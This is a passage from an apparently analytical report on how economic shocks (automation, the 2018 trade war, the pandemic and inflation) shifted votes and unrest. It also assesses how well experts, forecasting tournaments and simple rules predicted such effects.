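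It is harder to rule out that the robot studies are picking up the effect of trade. Both the American and the European estimates hold up after controlling for Chinese imports. Robots are concentrated in industries such as car-making, which overlap only to a limited extent with those hit hardest by Chinese competition. By one American estimate, robots also lowered turnout in presidential elections by about 1 percentage point per standard deviation of exposure, while Chinese imports had no such effect. Still, controlling for imports cannot fully separate the two effects if foreign competition led firms to buy robots.

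Studying older machines can partly separate the political effects of automation from those of Chinese imports, because the machines arrived before those imports surged. *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States* covers computer-controlled tools, which spread through American metalworking from the 1970s, soon after the automation scare of the 1960s had died down. Workers more exposed to these tools had less confidence in American institutions and identified less with the Democrats. Japanese and German competition was hurting some of the same industries by then, so it may explain part of this pattern.

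The distinction between automation and foreign competition matters more for forecasting the target of a political reaction than its size. If voters blame foreigners for harm caused by machines, the likely result is tariffs and immigration limits rather than restrictions on machines.

### From group averages to elections

If a quarter of voters are exposed to automation and each is 3.5 percentage points more likely than other people to vote for the radical right, the radical right's national share rises by less than 1 point. Radical-right parties averaged about 5% of the vote in the sample that produced the 3.5-point estimate, and their share has since grown by many times the increase this calculation gives. Stanig describes automation as one cause among many. Like the trade estimates, however, these comparisons do not capture any change in the mood of the whole country.

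These estimates could have supported a forecast that nationalist parties would do a few points better among manual workers in regions where firms bought many robots. Even that forecast could hold only where such a party existed, and Spain, despite its large car industry, had none until 2018.

Gallego and her co-authors list four possible reactions to workplace technology: voting left, punishing the government, supporting the radical right or not voting. They quote a 2019 review saying that research offers "very limited insight" into which one to expect. Studies of robots have filled some of that gap for factory workers in one period, but the people at risk may now be different. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, from 2025, links graduates' sense of being vulnerable to new technology with their choice of party, including support for right-wing populists.

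AI may also move votes in a different direction from robots. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that AI adoption raised the Democratic share of the vote in the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, partly because local economies improved. A forecaster who applied the robot estimates to the same places would have predicted a shift towards the Republicans. The paper's measure of adoption tracks demand for workers with AI skills, so it may capture the places that gained from AI better than those that lost.

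## 2018 to 2025: tariffs, the pandemic and inflation

After 2016, forecasters knew more about how economic shocks move votes. Studies of Chinese imports and robots had identified the places where votes shifted, and that year's failed forecasts had shown the risk of being nearly certain. Three new shocks tested how much these lessons improved their forecasts. The United States began a trade war with China in 2018, COVID-19 shut down much of the world economy in 2020, and in 2021 prices in many rich countries began to rise faster than at any time since the early 1980s.

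### Farmers, factory workers and the 2018 midterms

In 2018 Donald Trump raised tariffs on washing machines, solar panels, steel, aluminium and then about $250 billion of Chinese goods. His administration promised this would bring manufacturing back to America. His trade adviser Peter Navarro said in March that he did not believe any country would retaliate, but China, Canada, Mexico and the European Union had all done so by July.

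The retaliating governments seem to have expected economic losses to turn voters against Republicans. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that China chose its tariffs to hurt Republicans, mostly by taxing farm products. Journalists also expected farmers' losses to matter. On 1 November 2018, days before the midterm elections to Congress, a Reuters headline described the trade war looming over a divided farm belt. These were not forecasts of votes or seats. But if voters simply reward gains and punish losses, Republicans should have lost support in farming areas and gained it in the factory towns that US tariffs protected.

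Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024), in *Did Trump's trade war impact the 2018 election?*, tested both parts of this on the elections to the House of Representatives. They used each county's mix of jobs to calculate how much protection and retaliation it received per worker. In the average county, the new American tariffs came to $226 per worker and the foreign ones to $194, about half of which was on farm products.

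Republicans lost support where retaliatory tariffs were heavier, mainly in counties that Trump had narrowly lost in 2016. They made no measurable gains where US tariffs gave more protection. The $12 billion that the government promised farmers made a real difference in only a few counties. Blanchard and her co-authors estimate that retaliation explains about a fifth of the fall in the Republican vote and ten of the 40 seats the party lost. By the same method, they attribute eight of the lost seats to health care and fifteen to a new limit on tax deductions.

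The number of seats lost is less certain than the direction of the effect. An earlier version of the study, *Did Trump's Trade War Impact the 2018 Election?* (2020), put the loss at five seats, and the estimate doubled when the economists changed their method. Any such count is fragile because small changes in votes can change the result in several seats in a close election.

### Votes without jobs

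The 2018 result looked like a normal case of voters punishing a policy that hurt them. But the tariffs stayed, and Trump himself ran in 2020 and 2024. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who had earlier measured the effects of Chinese imports, and Anne Beck of the World Bank tracked local jobs until 2023 and presidential votes until 2024.

Researchers found no measurable gain in employment or earnings in areas protected by tariffs, even after five years. Protected industries did sell more, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and firms increased spending on machinery much more than payrolls. In the first two years, protection raised annual income by about $157 per person in the average area, but roughly two thirds of that went to owners of capital. Retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, but the effect later faded.

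Republicans still gained votes. In the average area, the import tariffs added about 0.81 points to Trump's share of the two-party vote after the trade war, while retaliation subtracted 0.07 points and farm subsidies added 0.04. Autor and colleagues calculate that without these effects Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024, and would have won Pennsylvania, and with it the presidency, by about 4,000 votes. As with the similar calculations for 2016, this result depends on the election having been very close. The margin of error on the 0.81-point estimate runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.5 points, and at the low end Trump would have won both Wisconsin and Michigan anyway.

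A policy could win votes without creating jobs if voters wrongly believed that it had helped them, or if they liked it for another reason. The economists found little sign of mistaken belief, since people in protected areas were no more likely than others to report that their household income had risen. This is only a partial test, because someone can believe that tariffs saved the local steel mill without getting a pay rise.

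There is better evidence that voters liked the confrontation itself. In an August 2019 poll, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% thought that American consumers were paying for them. This also fits Di Tella and Rodrik's finding that job losses create the most demand for import barriers when people blame trade for them, since a tariff targets trade whether or not it brings the jobs back.

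Autor and his co-authors add that the gain was largest in places that Chinese imports had hit hardest in the 2000s, at 1.07 points compared with 0.46 elsewhere. They read this as gratitude towards a president who confronted China. But those places also received about 2.3 times as much protection, which matches the ratio between the gains. On these averages, a given amount of protection went with about the same gain everywhere, so the comparison is weak evidence that earlier losses made voters more grateful.

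The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The 2018 House elections came only weeks after the largest round of tariffs, when farmers' losses were new and most of the compensation had not arrived. The government eventually paid farmers more than $23 billion. Blanchard, Bown and Chor also estimate less harm to Republicans from retaliation when they include the 2019 tariffs and use more detailed industry data. Anyone who used the 2018 midterms to predict the long-run politics of tariffs would have expected them to hurt Trump in 2024, and would probably have been wrong.

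Trump's 2025 tariffs were much larger and raised the average American tariff to its highest level since the 1930s. Their quickest political effect was in Canada, where the governing Liberals trailed by more than 20 points in January and won the election in April. Trump had also threatened to annex the country, and the Liberals had replaced an unpopular leader, so tariffs were only part of the cause.

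In the United States, Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia by more than ten points in November 2025 after campaigning on the cost of living. Ten days later Trump removed tariffs on beef, coffee, bananas and other foods. This suggests that he worried more about voters' anger over prices than about protecting those goods, few of which American factory towns produce. Two state elections aren't enough to separate the effect of tariffs from the usual midterm reaction against a president. Researchers can compare counties in the November 2026 midterms, as they did for 2018, but good estimates take time. The final version of the 2018 study appeared more than five years after the vote.

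### An election model meets a pandemic

Many economists forecast American presidential elections without asking anyone how they will vote. They collect past elections, measure how the economy was doing before each one, and find the line that best connects the economy to the governing party's share of the vote. In 1978 the Yale economist Ray Fair published the best-known model of this kind. A very simple version is

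$$V = a + b\,g + c\,I$$

where *V* is the governing party's share of the two-party vote, *g* is economic growth in the election year, and *I* is 1 if the sitting president is running and 0 if not. Suppose that *a* is 48, *b* is 0.7 and *c* is 4 (invented figures). With growth of 3%, a sitting president gets 48 + 2.1 + 4, or about 54%. With growth of −25%, the same equation gives 34.5%. Nothing in the formula tells the forecaster that the line may bend at such an extreme value.

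In October 2019 the research firm Moody's Analytics used three economic models to forecast that Trump would easily win re-election in 2020 (Morris, 2019, *This Often-Accurate Election Model Predicts Trump Will Win Re-election in a Landslide*). In February 2020 the consultancy Oxford Economics, whose model had picked the winner in 16 of the previous 18 elections, expected him to get 55% of the vote (Fortune, 2020). By May about 40 million Americans had lost their jobs, and the same model predicted 35% for Trump, which would have been the worst result for a governing party in a century.

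Trump received 46.8% of all votes in November, or 47.7% of the two-party vote. The two-party share is the fair comparison because Oxford's May forecast gave him 35% and Joe Biden the other 65%. That forecast was about 13 points too low, and the February one was about 7 points too high. A forecast that ignored the economy and repeated Trump's two-party share from 2016, 48.9%, would have missed by just over 1 point.

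Oxford Economics named the right winner in May, but its economic forecast was far too pessimistic. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the firm expected unemployment in early autumn to exceed its 10% peak after the 2008 crisis, and household income to be nearly 6% below its pre-pandemic level. Unemployment was 7.8% in September, and real disposable income was several per cent higher than before the pandemic because Congress had sent money to households and the unemployed. With a correct economic forecast, the firm would presumably have predicted a much closer race.

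Economic models also gave conflicting forecasts for 2020. Real disposable income rose by about 10% in the second quarter while output and employment collapsed. A model based on income growth pointed to a Trump landslide, and one based on output or jobs pointed to a heavy defeat for him. These measures fall together in normal recessions, so the choice between them had mattered little. Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, compared with a previous post-war high of 10.8%, so the 18 earlier elections were no guide to its effect. Voters may also not blame a president for a recession that began when people stayed at home to avoid a virus, but one election is not enough to test this.

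The Independent reported that Oxford Economics expected Trump to lose the 2020 popular vote by 30 points but the Electoral College by only 328 to 210. Lyndon Johnson took 486 electoral votes in 1964 when he won by 23 points, so the firm's separate model of the states must have implied a much smaller defeat for Trump. The state model was far closer than the national one to the final result, which was 306 to 232. Comparing the two forecasts would have shown that they were incompatible, but the national forecast attracted most of the attention.

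### Forecasts of unrest

In October 2020, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicted in *A Vicious Cycle* (Saadi Sedik and Xu, 2020) that without policy measures COVID-19 would probably increase inequality and trigger unrest. They had studied five earlier outbreaks, from SARS in 2003 to Zika in 2016, using monthly ratings of civil disorder in 133 countries. Unrest began to rise about 14 months after an outbreak and peaked after about 24.

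This was a much better forecast than most because it had a timetable, a condition and a mechanism, but the evidence behind it was weaker than it looked. Swine flu, which spread to 148 countries in 2009, was the only one of the five outbreaks to reach every region. European austerity and the Arab uprisings came fourteen to twenty-four months later. The economists' main equation does not adjust for worldwide events, so some of the unrest they attributed to swine flu probably came from the financial crisis and the spread of protest between Arab countries.

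In February 2021 Barrett, Chen and Li (2021), in *COVID's Long Shadow*, also warned that a crisis threatening to bring down the government was more likely in the two years after a severe epidemic. By December two of the three had reached a rather different conclusion. Using press reports of unrest in 130 countries since 1985, Barrett and Chen (2021), in *Social Repercussions of Pandemics*, found that the monthly likelihood of major unrest fell by about a fifth after an epidemic. Earthquakes, floods, storms and droughts had no clear effect, which suggests that fear of infection or bans on gatherings kept people away from crowds. Barrett and Chen suspected that the popular belief that epidemics lead to revolt came partly from historians choosing dramatic cases.

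The Economics Observatory cites a study in which 53 of 57 epidemics between the Black Death and the Spanish flu led to serious disorder. But disorder was common in those centuries, and a list of epidemics, however long, does not show how often it broke out without an epidemic.

Major unrest fell in March 2020 to its lowest level in almost five years and then recovered. *Social Unrest is Rising, Adding to Risks for Global Economy* (Barrett, 2022) reported that about 3% of countries had a large spike in February 2022, 23 months after the pandemic began, which was close to the highest level since the outbreak. That fits Saadi Sedik and Xu's timetable surprisingly well. People returned to the streets as restrictions ended, but *Reported Social Unrest Index* (Barrett, 2022), an update of the same index, shows that unrest was still generally below its level in 2019, when protests swept through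 Latin America.

Soldiers seized power in Myanmar, Mali, Guinea and Sudan in 2021 and twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, a much higher rate than in the 2010s, when there was roughly one successful coup a year. But the immediate causes were mostly jihadist insurgencies, a disputed election or quarrels between generals and civilian leaders. Sri Lanka fits the economic argument better. Tax cuts and heavy borrowing had already weakened the country's finances when the pandemic cut off its tourist income. It ran out of foreign currency for fuel and medicine, and crowds forced out President Gotabaya Rajapaksa in July 2022.

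The IMF economists' condition affects how to score their forecast, because many governments did adopt policy measures on a huge scale. A study by Farzanegan and Gholipour, described by the Economics Observatory, found that countries with more COVID deaths saw a larger rise in disorder in 2020–21, mainly where government support was below about 25% of GDP. This gives some support to the idea that government spending prevented unrest. But deaths explained only about 5% of the differences between countries, and the average conflict score rose by only 1.26%.

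The consultancy Verisk Maplecroft's forecast is harder to score. B&FT's *The risk of post-pandemic instability* reports that the firm expected protests to grow in 75 countries through 2022. A list that long will always include some striking successes, as with the Economist Intelligence Unit's list of 95 countries in 2009.

### Inflation and the elections of 2024

In 2021, economists mainly debated whether inflation would last. That December, Federal Reserve officials forecast that it would fall to 2.6% in 2022, but it was more than twice that. Anyone who trusted the forecast had little reason to expect political trouble from inflation.

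The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, a Democrat, expected both. He wrote in the *Washington Post* in November 2021 that uncontrolled inflation had helped to elect Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan, and that it risked bringing Trump back to power. This was an unusually good forecast, because Summers identified the cause, the direction of the effect and the person who would benefit three years ahead, although he gave no probability. It looked doubtful a year later, after the 2022 midterms. Many commentators had predicted a Republican wave, with inflation close to 8%, but the Democrats lost only nine House seats and gained one in the Senate.

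The reaction came in 2024 and extended far beyond the United States. Every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records, according to a *Financial Times* analysis reported by VOA. Across rich and poor democracies, more than 80% of governing parties lost seats or votes.

Governing parties usually lose votes even in good times, so their losses in 2024 need to be compared with a base rate. *What the 'Year of Democracy' Taught Us* (Goddard, 2024) quotes a count of twelve Western countries in which governing parties all lost votes that year. If governing parties lost votes in 70% of elections (an invented figure) and the results were independent, the chance of this happening in all twelve would be 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. A common cause is therefore very likely. But the size of the losses varied widely. Britain's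 Conservatives fell by 20 points and lost office, while Ireland's two main governing parties each lost less than half a point and stayed in power.

A governing party's ideology was a poor predictor of whether it would lose support. The left lost office in the United States and Portugal, and the right lost it in Britain. Opposition parties of various kinds also won in Ghana, Panama and Uruguay, as the Pew Research Center (2024) noted, while the long-dominant parties of South Africa and Japan lost their majorities. The American Prospect (2024) observed that nearly every party in office when inflation rose sharply had lost support, whatever its politics. A forecaster who used the rule Bartels found after 2008, that voters punish whoever governs in bad times, would have done better than one who expected hard times to favour the left or the right.

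The rule is little help in predicting which parties gain. In Britain, Labour won a huge majority although its vote share rose by less than 2 points, while the radical-right Reform UK gained 12 points. *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes* (Federle, Mohr and Schularick, 2024) measures the shift to extremist and populist parties in 365 elections in 18 rich countries since 1948. It defines an inflation surprise as actual inflation minus the forecast made a year earlier, mostly by the OECD. A surprise of 10 percentage points raised these parties' vote by 1.7 points, or 15%, about as much as a financial crisis did. The estimates also suggest that governing parties lose votes, but they are too imprecise to show how many.

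Wages appear to matter more than prices alone. The Kiel Institute's *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections* finds that radical parties gained 2.8 points when real wages grew unusually slowly and 1.3 points when pay kept up. *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, which compares American counties between 2021 and 2024, similarly finds that falling real wages predicted Republican gains better than high inflation did. Mexico may be another example. Its government had more than doubled the real minimum wage since 2018, and its candidate won 60% of the presidential vote in 2024, up from her predecessor's 53%.

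These effects are small compared with the actual changes in party support. Before the German election of February 2025, Jonathan Federle estimated that recent surprises in inflation and growth had probably raised support for radical parties by 2 points, according to the science news service idw. The Alternative for Germany, the Left and a new party that had split from the Left then gained about 19 points in total, though Federle was estimating the effect of only one cause.

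### Scoring the three shocks

| Part of the forecast | Trade war, 2018–19 | Pandemic | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Right that votes would move | Right that Trump would lose and protest would return | Right |
| Direction | Right for farm areas in 2018; right for protected areas only later, and without the promised jobs | The election models reversed themselves within three months | Right for those who expected voters to punish governments |
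| Size | No forecast of votes | About 13 points too low for Trump; unrest still below 2019 levels in early 2022 | No forecast; later estimates explain a small part of radical parties' gains |
| Timing | Losses came at once, gains by 2020 | Unrest returned roughly on the forecast timetable | Weaker than expected in 2022, strong in 2024 |
| Place | Right about farming areas | Lists of countries too long to be useful | Few foresaw that it would reach nearly every rich democracy |
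| Duration | Harm to farm areas faded; gains in protected areas lasted to 2024 | Forecast of two years of higher risk, hard to separate from other causes | No forecast; governments in Canada, Australia and Norway won again in 2025 |

Research on local exposure was most useful for predicting where the effects would fall, since economists could see which counties would suffer from Chinese retaliation as soon as Beijing published its list of targeted goods. It was much less useful for predicting how large the effects would be. Oxford Economics' 35% was the most precise forecast of the period and also the worst, and social scientists who entered forecasting tournaments during the pandemic struggled to beat simple rules. Summers saw the danger of inflation without any new method, relying on the American elections of 1968 and 1980 and the assumption that voters would again blame whoever was in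 office.

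## Experts scored against simple rules, 1984 to 2024

People remember Lawrence Summers's warning about inflation because it came true, and Oxford Economics' forecast that Trump would win 35% of the vote because it missed badly. A fairer test of experts collects forecasts before the events, scores all of them and compares the scores with those of simple rules. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known such test in the mid-1980s.

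### Tetlock's 284 experts

Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people whose jobs included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The forecasters typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tetlock gives a figure of 28,000 or 29,000 predictions, probably because each question asked for three probabilities and he counts them as one prediction.

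Each question offered three answers, usually that something would go up, go down or stay about the same. For example, a governing party could lose strength at the next election, keep its position or gain. Economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Experts rated the likelihood of each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. The questions tested whether experts could predict the direction and rough size of a change, mostly over one, three or five years.

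Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of several simple rules and statistical models. One rule, nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave every answer a one-in-three chance. Other rules assumed that the recent past would continue, or gave each answer a probability equal to its base rate. The most sophisticated methods were autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables.

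He also divided the experts by how they think, borrowing the terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, such as the power of free markets or the approach of environmental collapse. "Foxes" combine many ideas, expect exceptions and are less sure of themselves. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the book's combined scores for calibration and discrimination, where higher is better:

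| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Base rates from the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| Chimpanzee | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow set of cases | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, wide set of cases | −0.045 |

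Foxes, who drew on many ideas, did slightly better than chance, and hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, did worse than chance. Both did worse than simple extrapolation. But the worst performer was also a simple rule, so the accuracy of a base rate depends on choosing the right comparable cases. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, and specialists did no better in their own field than outside it. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock estimated that knowledge beyond roughly that of an attentive reader of a good newspaper does not improve forecasts.

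The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). He added that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

### Why one big idea makes worse forecasts

Foxes did better partly because they learned more from surprises. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory that gives the governing party an 80% chance of winning, while the rival theory gives it 20% (invented figures). The party loses. By Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence should change beliefs, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to

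$$\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}\approx 0.37$$

According to Collins, foxes moved about 59% of the distance the rule required, which would leave them 50% sure in this example. Hedgehogs moved 19% of the distance, which would leave them 64% sure, and they sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

Hedgehogs often excused their misses by arguing that the event had nearly happened, or that it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for these defences, but the gap between the groups remained. Others claimed to be right about the long run. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong.

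Tschoegl and Armstrong still find some use for hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and noticed that his clients read several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A hedgehog who sincerely defends an unusual view helps with that. Averaging hedgehogs' forecasts also cancels many of their extreme errors. The average of their forecasts beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Rorty's essays, for instance, would have been poor guides on their own but useful alongside cautious economists' forecasts.

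Foxes have their own weakness, which is giving too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked again after splitting the question into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among foxes, who could easily imagine each scenario. People who forecast the political effects of a shock by telling a story risk the same error. Each step added to a chain from closed factories to angry voters to a strongman makes the story more vivid but less likely.

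### Are experts really no better than chance?

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the common summary of Tetlock's book, that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, and complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. The British politician Michael Gove cited the book in the Brexit debate as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving the European Union.

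The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known criticism of the book. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he argued that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessing. Tetlock left out questions that specialists would find silly, which are the ones on which they would most easily beat chance. He also grouped the answers into sensible ranges, so a random guess could never be as absurd as growth of a million per cent. In *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan concludes that experts are overconfident about matters on which they disagree, which leaves open how reliable they are where they agree.

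Caplan is right that leaving out easy questions hurt the experts in the comparison with the chimpanzee, which stood for random guessing. But the omission does less to explain why they lost to the extrapolation rules, since easy questions would have helped those rules too. The omission matters for economic shocks because the questions on which economists agreed, such as whether cheaper clothing imports would cost garment workers their jobs, would have been too obvious for Tetlock's list.

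The only non-experts Tetlock tested were psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, and they did far worse than both the experts and random guessing. His book therefore gives no reason to trust the public over experts.

### What made forecasts better

Tetlock's experts answered alone, anonymously and with nothing at stake, so their results may understate what careful forecasters can do. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament to test this. Five research teams competed to make the most accurate probability forecasts on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe.

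Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure overstates the method's skill because it counts every day a question was open, including the last days, when the answer was often fairly clear. The comparison with rivals is more informative. The method was 60% more accurate than the simple average of untrained people working alone, and 40% more accurate than the other teams.

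Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the project's advantage over other teams. Training people to avoid common errors of judgement improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did having them work in teams or trade in prediction markets. The largest gain, about 35%, came from a better way of combining forecasts. The statisticians averaged the probabilities and then pushed the result away from 50%. A common formula for doing this is

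$$p^{*}=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}$$

where *p* is the average forecast and *a* is a number above 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that if several people each reach 70% from different evidence, someone with all the evidence would be surer than any of them. It fails when everyone relies on the same evidence. In 2016, most forecasters of the American election relied on the same polls, and the formula would have turned the *New York Times*'s 85% for Clinton into 97%.

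Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". Some specialists thought these forecasters had been lucky and expected their scores to fall back towards the average the next year, but that did not happen. In the tournament's second year, the superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year. It is less clear how much of their success came from talent and how much from the encouraging label and good teammates.

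Forecasters with strong records can still miss badly. In June 2016, superforecasters gave Leave an 11% chance of winning the Brexit referendum. That is one result among hundreds, but it concerned a voters' revolt, the kind of event that matters for this report.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Most of the tournament questions concerned events between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock and Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. But the political effects of Chinese imports took about a decade to show up in American elections.

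Tetlock tested longer-range forecasts in a side project. In 1988 and 1997, he asked a few dozen forecasters to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including successful secessions. By 2022 he could score all the answers. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better). "Experts" are people who had worked on the subject, and "others" are forecasters from the same panels who had not.

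| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status** | | | |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always give the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always give the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

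All the scores are low because change was rare. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists still beat it easily over 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance of declaring themselves nuclear powers within 25 years to the countries that did so, and 9% to those that did not. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

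Border specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and errors grew with time 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear status. This is probably because specialists can observe more of what determines nuclear status. A weapons programme takes years, and only a few countries have one, whereas a change of border may depend on a war or a decision that no leader has yet made. Specialists can also observe local exposure to an economic shock, but party behaviour, like border changes, may depend on decisions not yet made.

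The study also tested whether forecasters understand how risk builds up. If an event has a probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^{T}$$

If the yearly risk stays constant, a 10% risk over 5 years becomes 19% over 10 years and 41% over 25. Most people whose 5-year estimate was 10% or more raised it by less than this for the longer periods. The same arithmetic applies to the undated warnings of the 1990s. If a revolt against open trade had a 5% chance of coming each year (an invented figure), it had a 64% chance of coming within twenty years. Someone could reasonably have expected no revolt the following year and still thought the warning would probably come true.

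Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale went up in steps of 10%, so 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and the period was fairly calm. The nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war over ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but one war would have reversed the ranking. Any group of experts who play down a danger, as mainstream economists did with the politics of trade, will look more accurate than they are during a long calm period.

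### The pandemic tournaments

The studies closest to an economic shock began in the spring of 2020. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of researchers predicted twelve monthly measures of American society, including support for each main party, political polarization, life satisfaction and prejudice. Teams received more than three years of past data and could use any method. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts for the year from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams made 546 forecasts for the six months from November 2020.

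The organisers measured accuracy by

$$\text{scaled error}=\frac{\text{average miss of the forecast}}{\text{average month-to-month change in the past data}}$$

For example, if a party's support usually moves by 1 point a month and a team misses by 3 points on average, the scaled error is 3. A score of 1 means the team's average error was the same as the error from predicting no change from month to month before the pandemic. That standard is hard to meet in a pandemic year, so the organisers also compared the teams with three simple rules applied to the same data: the historical average, a random walk and a straight trend line.

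In the first tournament, the teams clearly beat all three rules on only one of the twelve measures, stereotypes about women's careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all concerning racial or gender bias. Politics was among the hardest subjects to predict, although party support was among the best measured because it came from reputable national polls. On polarization, the scientists did fairly well in the first tournament, but in the second their error was about twice that of a straight-line forecast.

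The organisers gave the same data to 802 members of the American public. The scientists were more accurate on four measures, including polarization, and no better on the other eight, including support for each party. The evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. These amateurs did much better against the experts than Tetlock's undergraduates had, perhaps because they could see the past data and tended to make forecasts close to it.

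Teams did better if a member had published on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before, and if they used past data and a simple model. Each of these advantages explained about 1% or less of the differences in accuracy. Adding more outside factors, such as the course of the pandemic, did not help. About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second.

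In the first tournament, errors were larger in the first six months (3.16) than in the last six (2.59), the opposite of what most forecasters would expect. Many measures jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back towards normal, while the teams had mostly assumed that the latest figures would persist. For teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had data from after the start of the pandemic. After a shock, six months of new data may therefore improve a forecast more than a shorter horizon does.

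### Which way would society move?

Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues set an easier test in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*. In April and May 2020, they asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, whether various aspects of American life would increase or decrease. Over six months, the scientists got the direction right 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and did no better than 394 members of the public.

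Accuracy varied widely by subject. Of the scientists, 73% correctly expected polarization to rise, although they overestimated the increase, and 89% correctly expected more depression. But only 13% were right about life satisfaction and 17% about loneliness.

Over a year accuracy fell to 35.1%, though that figure covers only five subjects and so is not strictly comparable. Part of the fall came from depression, which was below its April 2020 level a year later, an outcome only 9% had expected. The scientists correctly predicted that the shock would have an effect but misjudged how long it would last, which was a simpler form of the mistake made in the first tournament.

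In autumn 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked a new group of 270 scientists how the same things had changed over the previous six months. The scientists got the direction of change right 51.9% of the time. It is hard to predict what comes next without knowing what has just happened, so collecting current data may improve political forecasts more than better theory would.

The scientists were uncertain but still spoke to the press. Of 719 statements that psychological scientists made to the press early in the pandemic, 28% were predictions, 27% fell outside the speaker's field, and nearly half came without justification. Yet in a later survey, Americans expected psychologists to predict the pandemic's social effects better than most other groups.

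### From tournaments to economic shocks

These results apply only partly to the political effects of economic shocks. Tetlock's experts and the IARPA forecasters mostly predicted whether something would happen, such as a change of leader, and were rarely asked what would follow if a shock occurred. The pandemic studies tested predictions of how society would react to a shock, but they scored those predictions against the total change in society, which also reflected events such as the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. A forecaster could have judged the effect of the pandemic correctly and still scored badly.

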